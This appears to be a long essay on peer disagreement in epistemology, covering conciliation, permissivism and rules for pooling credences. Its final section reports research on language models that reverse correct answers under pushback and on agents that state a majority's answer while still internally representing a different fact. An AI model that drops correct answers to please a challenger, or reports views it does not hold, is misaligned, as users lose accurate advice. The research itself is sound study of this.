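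The restaurant bill is the harder case for Kelly. The $43 figure follows from the bill and the tip rate, just as a theorem follows from its proof. So the total evidence view seems to imply that the diner who added correctly should remain more confident of $43 than of $45, which hardly anyone accepts. Kelly could reply that one quick sum gives a person much weaker grounds than a proof she has recognised as a proof. But then the reliability of her method explains the difference between the two cases, and a defender of the equal weight view can give the same explanation.

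### Mistakes about what rationality requires

Misleading evidence can make a false belief rational. A detective may rationally suspect the wrong person if the real culprit planted the clues. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that beliefs about what rationality requires are an exception: a mistake about those requirements is itself a failure of rationality. He calls this the Fixed Point Thesis. It covers only questions that a person could in principle settle by thinking, so someone who misreads a requirement a friend scribbled on a napkin need not be irrational.

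Titelbaum concludes that the peer who judged the shared evidence correctly should keep her belief. He argues from the principle, which many philosophers accept, that it is never rational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose that a detective's evidence requires her to believe that the butler is guilty, but a misguided colleague makes it rational for her to think that her evidence forbids this belief. A perfectly rational detective would then believe that the butler is guilty while also believing that she ought not to. The principle rules this out, so the two suppositions cannot both be true.

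The argument leaves two conclusions open. Titelbaum concludes that the colleague's opinion can't make it rational for the detective to hold a mistaken belief about what rationality requires. A conciliationist can say instead that the opinion changes what she is required to believe. If she should now be less sure that the butler is guilty, she is correct to think so.

Titelbaum could answer that the clues supported the butler's guilt before the colleague spoke, and that the thesis also forbids false beliefs about what they supported then. But a peer's dissent usually gives someone a reason to suspend judgement about what the evidence supports, as Matheson's graduate student does. Suspending judgement doesn't violate the thesis, which, as Titelbaum states it, forbids false beliefs about rationality but allows having no belief.

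Others reject the thesis or the principle behind it. In *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017), Claire Field argues against the thesis, starting from the natural thought that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken. Brian Weatherson argues against a practical version of the principle, using the example of Frances, a student whose brilliant professors persuade her that lying is always wrong. When a man with an axe comes looking for her flatmate, Weatherson thinks she should lie to him while still believing that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that whatever gives Frances reason to believe her professors also gives her reason to obey them, so if she has enough reason to lie, she also has enough reason to doubt what they taught her.

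Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's view, which Matheson discusses, allows someone to rationally believe a claim while thinking that her evidence doesn't support it. Matheson objects with Elga's story about a friend, Daria, who believes in astrology. Daria accepts that studies provide strong evidence against astrology and that she has no comparable evidence for it, but she keeps believing in it because it makes her happy. If it could be rational to hold these attitudes together, showing Daria that the evidence was against her would give her no reason to change her mind.

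This makes Titelbaum's principle attractive, but his use of it creates a serious problem. Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, read her gauges correctly. If she needn't revise a correct judgement of the evidence when a peer disagrees, it is hard to see why she should revise it when warned about her altitude, and she could then fly on over the Pacific as confident as before.

### Evidence that allows more than one opinion

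Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion. If it is true, peers may disagree without either having made a mistake. The opposing uniqueness thesis holds that, for any body of evidence and any claim, only one level of confidence in the claim is rational.

Kelly thinks the equal weight view depends on uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence supports only one reasonable credence in a claim. He describes two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 in a claim and the other with a slightly lower one. Both credences are reasonable, and each person knew in advance that she would find the other's reasonable. The equal weight view requires both to adjust their credences, and Kelly sees no reason for them to do so.

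Bayesians, who treat rational learning as the updating of probabilities, often expect differences like this. Suppose two people learn something that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. The person who started with a credence of 0.5 in the claim should move to 0.8, and the person who started with 0.4 should move to about 0.73. Both will then have responded correctly to what they learned. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them must have started with an irrational credence. Many Bayesians think that some starting credences are irrational, but few think that only one is rational.

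A result by the economist Robert Aumann relies on the same assumption about starting points. He proved in 1976 that two people cannot disagree if they share the same starting probabilities, update as Bayesians do, and have common knowledge of each other's opinions, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. As Kelly points out, people who share starting probabilities already agree about what any piece of evidence would show. Peers who disagree after seeing the same evidence may not have agreed about that, so the result doesn't prove that peers must always reach agreement.

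Permissivism is most plausible for small differences in confidence, such as between 0.8 and 0.73. It doesn't help the diner, since at most one of $43 and $45 can be right. It is also less convincing when one peer is at 0.8 and the other is at 0.2. To stay at 0.8 on these grounds, the first would have to accept that the evidence allows a reasonable person to think the claim is probably false. Some people may accept this about a philosophical claim, but it would be odd for a surgeon to accept it about the case for an operation.

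As the case of the two copy-editors showed, conciliation doesn't need uniqueness if peers are people who are equally likely to be right. Even if neither has reasoned badly, each has as much reason to trust the other's answer as her own. Uniqueness gives a quicker argument for conciliation, because it guarantees that at least one peer has misjudged their shared evidence.

### Private evidence and self-trust

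Peers may not have the same evidence, because describing an intuition to someone doesn't give them the intuition. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1996 that someone who disagrees with a peer can therefore appeal to an insight that she can't communicate. The peer might agree with her if he had it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this with a case from Richard Feldman. Two people with equally good eyesight look out over a college quad. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle, which would not be unusual. The other seems to see nobody there. Each knows the other is honest, and each has an experience the other lacks. Feldman thinks both should become much less confident. The first can't dismiss the second for lacking her experience, because she lacks his. Private evidence favours one person only if she has a reason to think hers is better.

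Michael Huemer argues that an experience is stronger evidence for the person who has it than for anyone else. This would give both people on the quad a reason to favour their own experience, so one would remain confident that the dean was there and the other that he wasn't. It is hard to see how following this rule would make either of them more accurate.

Other philosophers argue from self-trust. Richard Foley holds that a person may judge a dispute using the faculties and opinions she has confidence in, even when the other person is challenging them. Ralph Wedgwood defends a basic bias towards one's own mental states. Both start from the fact that nobody can judge a dispute from outside her own point of view.

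That much is true, but she also believes that the other person is her peer and that he disagrees. If she trusts her faculties, she should trust them about these things too, and they give her a reason for doubt. Self-trust would also justify too many people in keeping their beliefs. A novice relies on her own faculties as much as an expert does, but she should usually give way when an expert corrects her. Self-trust may be unavoidable and still not be a strong enough reason to settle a disagreement.

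Alvin Plantinga similarly suggests that if a claim still seems true to someone after she has heard a peer deny it, she may be doing the best she can by continuing to believe it. But a claim can keep seeming true long after a person has good reason to reject it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer to many people just after they have measured both.

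### Telling from the inside who judged well

Two of these arguments, the one from cancellation and Titelbaum's, would let a person keep her original confidence even when a peer sharply disagrees, provided that she judged the evidence correctly. The argument from cancellation fails because she already held her own opinion before the dispute, and Titelbaum's fails because it doesn't rule out suspending judgement about the evidence. Permissivism can justify keeping the original confidence when the two credences are close and both reasonable. Private evidence can justify it only when a person has grounds for thinking that her evidence is better, and then the other person is arguably no longer her peer. The total evidence view supports a smaller loss of confidence than equal weight would require, and only for someone whose original evidence really was strong. Self-trust also supports, at most,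 a smaller loss than equal weight would require.

All the arguments that favour the peer who judged the evidence correctly share a practical problem. If there are 100 disputes in which one peer has judged the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, then according to the right-reasons view, the 100 who judged correctly should keep their beliefs and the other 100 should change theirs. But each of the 200 thinks she is the one who judged correctly. If they all try to follow the view, they will all keep their beliefs, and half of them will be wrong to do so.

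Kelly accepts that people often can't tell whether they have judged better than someone who disagrees with them. In one of his cases, you join a seminar and take another member to be your peer. Over the term he often disagrees with you, and his arguments and his answers to objections seem weak, so you stop regarding him as a peer. Kelly thinks this may be reasonable if what he said really was weak, but not if you were too attached to your own views to see its merits. The two situations may feel the same to you. Kelly uses the case to answer Elga's track-record argument, which he thinks would wrongly rule out downgrading someone because his reasoning in these disputes seemed weak. He agrees with Elga that nobody should favour herself in every dispute, and claims only that the person who has in fact judged better may come to trust herself more.

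Kelly's defence is that a difference can matter even when it is hard to detect. This is plausible if the aim is to say which beliefs are rational, but advice for someone in the middle of a dispute has to rely on a sign she can recognise. Kelly thinks people who reason well have some awareness that they have done so, which may give someone in a dispute a slight advantage. Suppose exactly one of two peers is right, and each is equally likely to be. On rechecking, someone who reasoned correctly finds no mistake 90 per cent of the time, and someone who made a mistake finds none 60 per cent of the time. If one peer rechecks and finds no mistake, she should be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, confident that she is right. If the other peer then rechecks and honestly reports that he found none either, she should go back to 50 per cent.

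## How far to move: rules for combining credences

Someone who rechecks her reasoning can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, to work out how much the result should move her. She can use the same theorem when she learns another person's credence. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its denial. A credence of 0.8, for example, is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

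new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the peer would report this credence if the claim were true, divided by the chance that he would report it if the claim were false.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a reader who is 40 per cent confident that a candidate will win an election. She then reads a column by an equally well-informed writer who puts the chance at 80 per cent. Suppose she thinks the columnist would be three times as likely to give this figure if the candidate were going to win than if the candidate were going to lose. Her odds should then triple from 2:3 to 2:1, which is a credence of about 67 per cent. If she thinks the columnist would have written 80 per cent whatever the candidate's prospects, she should stay at 40 per cent.

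### Why people need a shortcut

Philosophers call this conditionalising on the peer's credence. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, think it is the right response for anyone who can do it, but they doubt that many people can. A person would need to know in advance how likely her peer was to report each possible credence. Two claims can be true or false in four combinations. If the peer's credences in these four come in multiples of 0.25, he could report 35 different sets of credences, so she needs an opinion about 140 combinations of facts and reports. With two peers and multiples of 0.1, she needs an opinion about more than 300,000.

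A person often won't have any such opinions. Someone who has just met a professor from Helsinki may decide to treat her as a peer on some question, but he can hardly have worked out beforehand what she was likely to think about it. Eder adds in *Disagreement in a Group* that a person could conditionalise only if they already knew how to react to disagreement. The theorem therefore gives little help to someone still deciding how much a peer's opinion should count.

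Philosophers have looked instead for simple pooling rules, which are formulas that turn several credences into one.

### Splitting the difference

The most familiar pooling rule is linear averaging, in which peers with credences *p* and *q* both move to (*p* + *q*)/2. The equal weight view doesn't require this rule, though many philosophers treat it as the view's definition. According to Easwaran and colleagues, giving equal weight only means that swapping the two peers' credences must not change the result, and many formulas satisfy that condition.

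One problem with averaging is that the result depends on the order in which a person meets her peers. Suppose she starts at 0.2. If she meets a peer at 0.6 and then one at 0.9, she moves to 0.4 and then to 0.65. In the reverse order, she moves to 0.55 and then to 0.575. The order matters because whoever she meets last gets half the total weight. She could avoid this by averaging all three credences at once, which gives about 0.57, but she would have to remember, for every claim, how many people had already influenced her.

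Averaging can also create connections between events that both peers think are unrelated. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, describe two meteorologists who disagree about whether it will rain in Riga tomorrow and whether a biased coin will land heads today. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather, so each multiplies their credences in the two events to get a credence that both will happen.

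| | Heads | Rain | Heads and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meteorologist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Second meteorologist | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.205 |

If rain and the coin toss are unrelated, the credence that it will rain and the coin will land heads should be 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.19. If it is 0.205 instead, the meteorologists should become more confident of rain when they learn that the coin landed heads, moving from 0.475 to about 0.51. Elkin and Wheeler point out that the meteorologists should then be willing to pay to learn how the coin landed, which is absurd.

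If the meteorologists keep treating the coin as irrelevant, they will have two prices for the same bet. A ticket that pays €100 if the coin lands heads and it rains is worth €20.50 on one calculation and €19 on the other. A gambler who bought it from them for €19 and sold it back for €20.50 would make €1.50 whatever happened. Elkin and Wheeler give a longer version of this argument with several tickets.

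The link appears because averaging is equivalent to thinking that one of the two meteorologists is right about everything, and that each is equally likely to be the one. If the coin lands heads, the second meteorologist, who thought heads more likely, also looks like the better guide to the weather. That would make sense only if people who judged coins well also judged the weather well.

Sometimes a disagreement does create a link of this kind. In another case from Elkin and Wheeler, two peers know that each of two urns holds either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white balls and one red. One peer is sure that both urns are mostly red, and the other is sure that both are mostly white. Before they share their views, neither expects to learn anything about the second urn from a ball drawn from the first. Afterwards, a red ball from the first urn is good evidence that the second is mostly red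 too.

A defender of averaging could average the credences in heads and in rain separately and then multiply the two averages, which gives the right answer of 0.19. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this is sometimes the obvious thing to do, but they object that we can't tell from the averaging formula when to do it.

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that averaging can reverse a connection on which both peers agree. We can put their abstract example in terms of snow and a football match. One peer gives the match a 40 per cent chance of going ahead, or 33 per cent if it snows. The other gives it 70 per cent, or 69 per cent if it snows. Both therefore think that snow makes the match less likely, but the first gives snow a 30 per cent chance and the second gives it 80 per cent. After they average their credences in every combination of events, they give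 the match 55 per cent, or 59 per cent if it snows, so they now think that snow makes the match more likely.

In the same example, the result depends on when the peers learn about the snow. If they average before learning that it has snowed, they give the match 59 per cent. If they average afterwards, they give it 51 per cent. Jehle and Fitelson consider looser rules that only require peers to end up near the midpoint. In this example, the peers can avoid the problem only if the rule lets them miss the midpoint by more than 1/16.

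Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, replies that the order in which people acquire evidence sometimes should matter. If two detectives are about to interview a witness, each should usually think through the witness's evidence before they compare opinions, because each then also learns what the other makes of that evidence. But if only a calculation they agree on remains, they should compare opinions before doing it, so that their final figures are consistent. This advice is sensible when people can choose the order, but it doesn't help someone who happens to hear one peer before another.

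### Multiplying the odds

Easwaran and colleagues propose a different rule called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". Two peers with credences *p* and *q* both move to:

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

With credences of 0.8 and 0.9, this is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.973. This is equivalent to multiplying the peers' odds, so odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 give 36 to 1.

| Peers' credences | Average | Upco |
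|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.973 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.9987 |

The two rules give the same result when the peers are equally confident of opposite answers, as in the first row. So does any other rule that treats the peers alike and the two answers alike. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that philosophers came to identify equal weight with averaging because they so often use examples of this kind.

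Upco follows from Bayes' theorem if you assume that a peer is *q*/(1 − *q*) times as likely to report a credence of *q* if the claim is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio equals the peer's own odds, so a report of 0.8 is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The assumption can hold even for a peer who nearly always reports credences close to 0.5, as long as his reports have these likelihood ratios.

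Because the order of multiplication makes no difference, the person who starts at 0.2 ends up at about 0.77 after meeting peers at 0.6 and 0.9 in either order. Upco also works better for the meteorologists. If they apply it to all four combinations of heads or tails and rain or no rain, they get about 0.27 for heads, 0.45 for rain and 0.12 for both, which is the product of the first two.

Pettigrew and Weisberg have proved a result that gives Upco a special status. Their reader sees a column about one candidate and then another about a different race. After each column, she combines the writer's credence with her own and adjusts her related opinions, such as whether her party will win a majority. To do this, she keeps her views about how likely a majority is if the candidate wins and if he loses, and applies them to her new credence that he will win. Upco is the only rule that always leaves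 her with the same opinions whichever column she reads first, provided that the rule meets four conditions:

- It gives the same result if the two people swap credences.
- It leaves two people at 0.5 where they are.
- When the other person is at 0.5, a higher starting credence always leads to a higher final one.
- A tiny change in a starting credence never causes a sudden jump in the result.

They don't think these conditions always hold. For instance, if two people know nothing about a question, that might be a sign that someone is hiding information from everyone. The order in which people are consulted should sometimes matter too, as when a pundit would take offence at being consulted second and start making wild claims.

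#### Where Upco goes wrong

Someone who uses Upco does not change their credence when a peer's is 0.5. That is reasonable if the peer has no relevant evidence, but less reasonable if he has studied the question for years and found the arguments evenly balanced. His opinion then seems to be a reason for someone at 0.9 to become less confident. On Kelly's total evidence view, opposing opinions of equal strength can support agnosticism, but with Upco they cancel out completely.

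The result also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, so you give each day a credence of 1/365. Alice tells you it is 8 or 9 April and gives each date a credence of 0.5. If you apply Upco to the question "8 April or not?", you stay at 1/365, as if she had told you nothing. If you apply it to all 365 days, you correctly move to 0.5 for each of the two dates.

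Upco also has trouble with certainty. If one peer has a credence of 1 and the other has 0, the formula gives 0/0, and if only one is certain, the result is that person's credence. The most common mistake, though, is probably to use Upco on opinions that rest on the same information, because hearing the same fact several times can then make someone almost certain.

### Whether agreement should raise confidence

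In Christensen's dosage case, a doctor who is 0.97 confident in a dose learns that a colleague, who worked it out separately, is 0.96 confident in the same dose. If she averages the two credences, she drops to 0.965, so her colleague's agreement makes her less sure. Upco raises her credence to 0.9987. Easwaran and colleagues agree with Christensen that she should become more confident, because it is extremely unlikely that both doctors have misjudged the dose so badly. They call this effect synergy.

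Elkin and Wheeler think she shouldn't. Under their Reasonable Range Principle, peers must end up between the lowest and highest credences they started with. The colleague is slightly less confident than the doctor that the two of them have avoided a mistake, so Elkin and Wheeler think it would be absurd for her to infer from his opinion that a mistake is less likely than she had thought. In their view, she could do so only if she believed his judgement was biased away from the truth in a way that hers was not.

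This argument leaves out the evidence the doctor gains from her colleague's agreement. He chose 0.96 before he knew her answer, so that figure doesn't include the effect of their agreement. Each doctor's main doubt is that they may have made a slip in their own working, and two people who make separate slips seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. Suppose there are ten possible doses and mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. The chance that both doctors went wrong and got the same dose is 0.03 × 0.04 ÷ 9, or about 0.00013, while the chance that both are right is about 0.93. On these assumptions, the doctor should be more than 99.9 per cent confident.

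The principle is more convincing when people rely on the same source. Suppose two people read the same forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain, and each adopts a credence of 0.8. Upco would raise both credences to 0.94, but they should stay at 0.8 because neither person has told the other anything new.

Part of the dispute is therefore about who counts as a peer. Elkin and Wheeler define peers as people with the same evidence, while Easwaran and colleagues use the word for people whose evidence and reasoning probably differ. But two people with the same evidence can still judge it separately. The doctors may have the same patient notes, and Christensen's diners have the same bill. Easwaran and colleagues argue that Upco is suitable for the bill because each diner's chance of making a mistake is the same whether or not the other makes one. Suppose there are ten possible answers. One diner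 gives $43 a credence of 0.9, the other gives $45 the same credence, and each spreads the rest evenly over the other nine answers. After using Upco, both diners give $43 and $45 a credence of about 0.48 each, close to the 0.47 in the earlier worked example.

Agreement should have a smaller effect when the shared evidence is inconclusive. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists with the same data. Each is certain that the data support either a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of rain, and is 75 per cent confident that it is 60, so each has a credence of 0.55 in rain. When they find that they agree, they should apply Upco to what the data support, which raises their confidence in the 60 per cent figure from 75 to 90 per cent. Their credence in rain then rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Further agreement could bring it closer to 0.6 but not above, because the data could not support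 a higher chance.

When people judge the same evidence separately and agree, they are more likely to have judged it correctly. Their agreement makes the answer to a sum almost certain, but in a weather forecast it removes none of the uncertainty that comes from the data.

#### Removing what the peers share

Easwaran and colleagues offer a correction for shared background knowledge. Suppose three friends in Southern California each have a credence of 0.8 that Saturday will be sunny, because it is sunny there 80 per cent of the time. Multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 64 to 1, a credence of about 0.98, but this counts the same fact three times. The correction is to divide by the odds they all started from, once for each person after the first. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ (4 × 4) = 4, so they stay at 0.8. If two of the friends then see separate evidence about Saturday's weather and both move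 to 0.9, the result is 4 × 9 × 9 ÷ (4 × 4), or about 20 to 1, so all three should be about 95 per cent confident.

Upco needs a different correction when peers have already talked to each other. Suppose someone at 0.8 hears from two independent peers at 0.6. With Upco, she moves to 0.9. But if the two peers confer first, each moves to 0.69, and if she then counts both new opinions in full, she reaches 0.95. She can reach 0.9 instead by giving each peer a weight of one half, which means taking the square root of their odds before multiplying. Smaller weights could also correct for peers who tend to make the same mistakes, as AI models may, but Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether there is a simple way to handle such correlations.

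If everyone's weights, including her own, add up to 1, the rule becomes a form of geometric pooling. Two people with credence 0.8 then stay at 0.8, which is right if their only evidence is the same forecast but wrong if they have separate evidence.

The safest way to avoid counting evidence twice is to combine the evidence itself. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ahmed, who has seen a coin land heads on 30 of 100 tosses, and Beatrice, who has seen 3 heads in 10. Each has a credence of 0.3 that the next toss will land heads. If they watched different tosses, they have seen 33 heads in 110 between them and should stay at 0.3. Applying Upco directly to their credences in heads would give about 0.16, which is lower than their evidence could justify.

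Their matching credences also do not show how much evidence each of them has. If the next ten tosses all land heads, Ahmed's proportion rises only to 40 in 110, or about 0.36, while Beatrice's rises to 13 in 20, or 0.65. If Beatrice had instead seen 8 heads in her original 10 tosses, the average of their credences would be 0.55, but their combined record would be 38 heads in 110, or about 0.35. If they had both seen some of the same tosses, they would need to count those only once.

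Upco can do the same if Ahmed and Beatrice apply it to the possible biases of the coin rather than to heads and tails. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) explain in *Updating on the evidence of others* that when people's opinions are about objective chances, using Upco in effect adds one person's evidence to the other's. Babic and colleagues find that Upco matches their own method when the evidence is independent and the starting opinions are uniform.

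Combining evidence won't settle every disagreement, because people can still disagree about what the evidence shows. Eder proposes that groups also combine their "reasoning commitments", their views about how strongly different kinds of evidence support a claim. In a case of Feldman's, one detective has evidence against Lefty and another has evidence against Righty. If they only average their credences, neither uses what the other has found. They should combine their evidence first, then deal with any remaining disagreement about what it shows. When people can't share their evidence, Babic and colleagues give no set procedure, but they suggest using their method to check which combined credences would be reasonable.

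### Keeping the whole range

All these rules produce a single number, but a disagreement may leave a person with no good reason to pick one number over another. Elkin and Wheeler propose that peers instead keep the whole set of their opinions. If one meteorologist gives rain a credence of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.55, each should adopt a credence that ranges from 0.4 to 0.55, which philosophers call an imprecise credence.

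Keeping both opinions as a set gives a formal model of suspended judgement. It suits the earlier forecasters at 0.8 and 0.9, who had no reason to move to 0.5. It also preserves the peers' agreement about which events are unrelated. Both original opinions treat the coin as irrelevant to the weather, and the set excludes the average that would falsely link the two events. Elkin and Wheeler therefore warn against adding all the averages between the peers' opinions to the set.

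Weber defends a similar idea that he calls "spreading the difference". Richard gives a credence of 1/4 to the claim that their friend Pete will drink more than three beers tonight, and Siena gives it 3/4. They learn from their disagreement that at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, but not that the right credence is halfway between theirs. Weber thinks they should have no view about where between 1/4 and 3/4 the right credence lies.

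He reads Elkin and Wheeler as allowing each peer to adopt any credence in the range, whereas he thinks peers should adopt none of the credences in it. The difference may be smaller than he suggests, because Elkin and Wheeler also say that all the peers should adopt the set itself.

A range seems right when Richard and Siena have no idea how to weigh one opinion against the other, but it is less convincing if they have a record of past disagreements. Suppose Pete drank more than three beers on half of the previous evenings when one of them said 1/4 and the other said 3/4. They would then have good evidence for exactly 1/2. The same applies to the restaurant bill. For sums that are easy to check, Weber replaces the range with two values, 0 and 1, because the arithmetic makes $43 either certainly right or certainly wrong. But the diners know how often each of them is right when they differ,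 and a credence of about 0.47 uses that knowledge.

Ranges don't remove every problem about order either. Suppose Richard gives two unrelated events credences of 1/4 and 3/4, and Siena gives them 3/4 and 1/4. If each first works out the chance that both events will happen, both get 3/16. If they instead compare opinions about each event first and then multiply, Weber's approach gives them a range from 1/16 to 9/16. Weber recommends comparing opinions first in such cases, but it is odd that this leaves them so uncertain about a figure they would otherwise have agreed on.

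#### Acting on a range

Elkin and Wheeler explain ranges in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays €1 if it rains, and the first meteorologist thinks it is worth €0.40 while the second thinks it is worth €0.55. After they learn that they disagree, neither should pay more than €0.40 for the ticket or sell it for less than €0.55, because each takes the other's refusal to trade at some price as a warning that the price may be bad. Elkin and Wheeler also use this argument against steadfast views. If the second meteorologist keeps buying at €0.55, she ignores a sign that she is paying too much.

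Elkin argues in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* that keeping the set of opinions, instead of averaging them, protects a group from trades that its members would regret. If the meteorologists averaged, they would value the ticket at €0.475, so they would buy it for €0.45, which the first thinks is too much, or sell it for €0.50, which the second thinks is too little.

Unlike a bet, many decisions can't be refused. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert can hire a tent for €500, and will lose €1,000 if it rains and she has no tent. She should hire the tent if her credence in rain is above 0.5. Averaging gives 0.475 and Upco gives 0.45, so both rules favour not hiring it. With a range from 0.4 to 0.55, her expected loss without a tent is anywhere from €400 to €550. The tent costs €500, so the range alone doesn't settle what she should do.

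She can add a rule for such cases, such as choosing the option with the smaller worst expected loss. She will then hire the tent, because €500 is less than €550. This choice is cautious because of the added rule, not because of the evidence about rain, and a different rule could favour the opposite choice.

A range also leaves out how many people hold each opinion. If nine peers are at 0.9 and one is at 0.1, the range is the same as if they had split five against five. Elkin and Wheeler accept that a lone dissenter may sometimes have to adopt the majority's opinion, but deciding when requires further evidence about who is likely to be right. And if belief requires a credence of 0.8, a range from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't settle whether the person still believes the claim.

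### Choosing a rule

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) judge rules by their formal properties and by the practical and epistemic goals they might meet. For an individual deciding how far to move, the most important question is usually how much of the peers' evidence and reasoning is independent.

| Rule | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalising on the peer's credence | You know how likely the peer was to report this credence if the claim were true and if it were false | Most people don't have these figures, and the calculation soon becomes too large |
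| Linear averaging | The right credence lies midway between the peers' opinions | The order of peers matters, unrelated events become linked, and agreement never raises confidence |
| Upco | The peers' evidence or errors are separate, and 0.5 is neutral for a yes-or-no question | Shared information counts more than once, and the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities |
| Geometric pooling | The peers' opinions together carry the weight of one independent opinion | Agreement based on separate evidence never raises confidence |
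| Combining the evidence | The peers can share their evidence and identify any overlap | It gives no recipe when the evidence is unavailable |
| Keeping a range | Nothing favours one opinion in the range over another | It may not settle a decision, and it leaves out how many people hold each opinion |

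## What a language model does when told that it is wrong

All these rules start from credences, and a language model doesn't come with any. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone studying how a model responds to disagreement must first decide what to count as its belief and its confidence.

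### What can stand for belief and confidence

A model's answer is the closest thing it has to an outright belief. Researchers mostly measure its confidence in one of three ways. They prompt the model to state a number, look up the probability of the tokens in its answer, or repeat the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. If the answer is yes in seven runs out of ten, they can treat the model's credence in yes as 0.7.

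*Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes deriving a model's credence in a claim from the probabilities of all the replies that would agree or disagree with it. Some of the probability goes to replies that do neither, such as a statement that an AI can't address the question, but comparing only agreement with disagreement would solve that problem. A reply like "I doubt it", which describes the model's own uncertainty, is harder to count.

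These measures need not reveal beliefs of the kind people have. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) treats the probabilities a model states as "behavioral commitments" and assumes nothing about what underlies them. That is enough for judging a model's advice, since a user has only the output to judge by.

A model's stated confidence can differ widely from the probability of its answer tokens. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models answered questions with ten options, and their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability of their answer tokens. Stated confidence also tends to cluster near 100 per cent. Across 24,500 answers in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), about three quarters of them right, it averaged 99.5 per cent for the right answers and 97.2 per cent for the wrong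 ones. Anyone who used these figures in a pooling rule would be assigning odds of about 35 to 1 that a typical wrong answer was right.

Stated confidence does carry some information. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, forms an internal signal of confidence just after its answer, before it reaches any request for a rating. When they transplanted this signal from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. The signal also contained information that the token probabilities lacked. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that token probabilities track whether an answer is correct, while stated confidence tracks how ready the model is to commit to it. Researchers still dispute which measure is better calibrated,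 meaning which comes closer to being right 80 per cent of the time on answers given 80 per cent confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the result can depend on how the two measures are compared, even for the same answers.

A model can also change its answer while still representing information that supported its original one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes agents answering questions that depend on an intermediate fact. For example, a question about the capital of the country where someone was born depends on which country that is. When an agent gave in and stated the majority's answer, researchers could still read its original intermediate fact from its internal activity. That doesn't prove the agent still believed that fact. A reversal also doesn't show that the model believed its first answer, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that not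 every reversal under challenge is irrational.

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) offers a workable test for suspended judgement. A model suspends judgement when it explicitly declines to endorse either a claim or its denial. If it says that nothing is certain and then repeats the claim, it hasn't suspended judgement.

### When changing answers improves accuracy

Suppose a model has answered a set of yes/no questions and may now reverse any of its answers. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, worked out when this makes it more accurate. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model reverses, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it reverses. Reversing a right answer always loses a point and reversing a wrong one always gains a point, so:

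change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

This is positive only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If it then reverses 10 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, it loses 90 right answers and gains 50, so its accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent. The model was five times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, but its accuracy would have risen only if it had been more than nine times as likely. This threshold rises with the model's initial accuracy, from 1.5 times for a model that starts at 60 per cent to 99 times for one that starts at 99 per cent.

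The break-even ratio, *a*/(1 − *a*), is the odds that a first answer was right, so the break-even condition is Bayes' theorem in another form. The model's decision to reverse an answer is evidence against that answer, with a likelihood ratio of *b*/*h*, and reversing improves accuracy only if this likelihood ratio is greater than the original odds.

The condition is stricter when there are more than two options, because a model that changes a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. If that happens half the time, the model in the example gains only 25 correct answers and would need a ratio above 18.

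### How models fare against the break-even rule

Tang and Lin tested models on 1,989 yes/no questions about medical research, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After a model answered, they continued from that answer in three separate ways. The first only asked the model to reconsider. The second added that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and the third also described that assistant as specialised in the field. Tang and Lin made up this assistant and gave no reasons for its answer.

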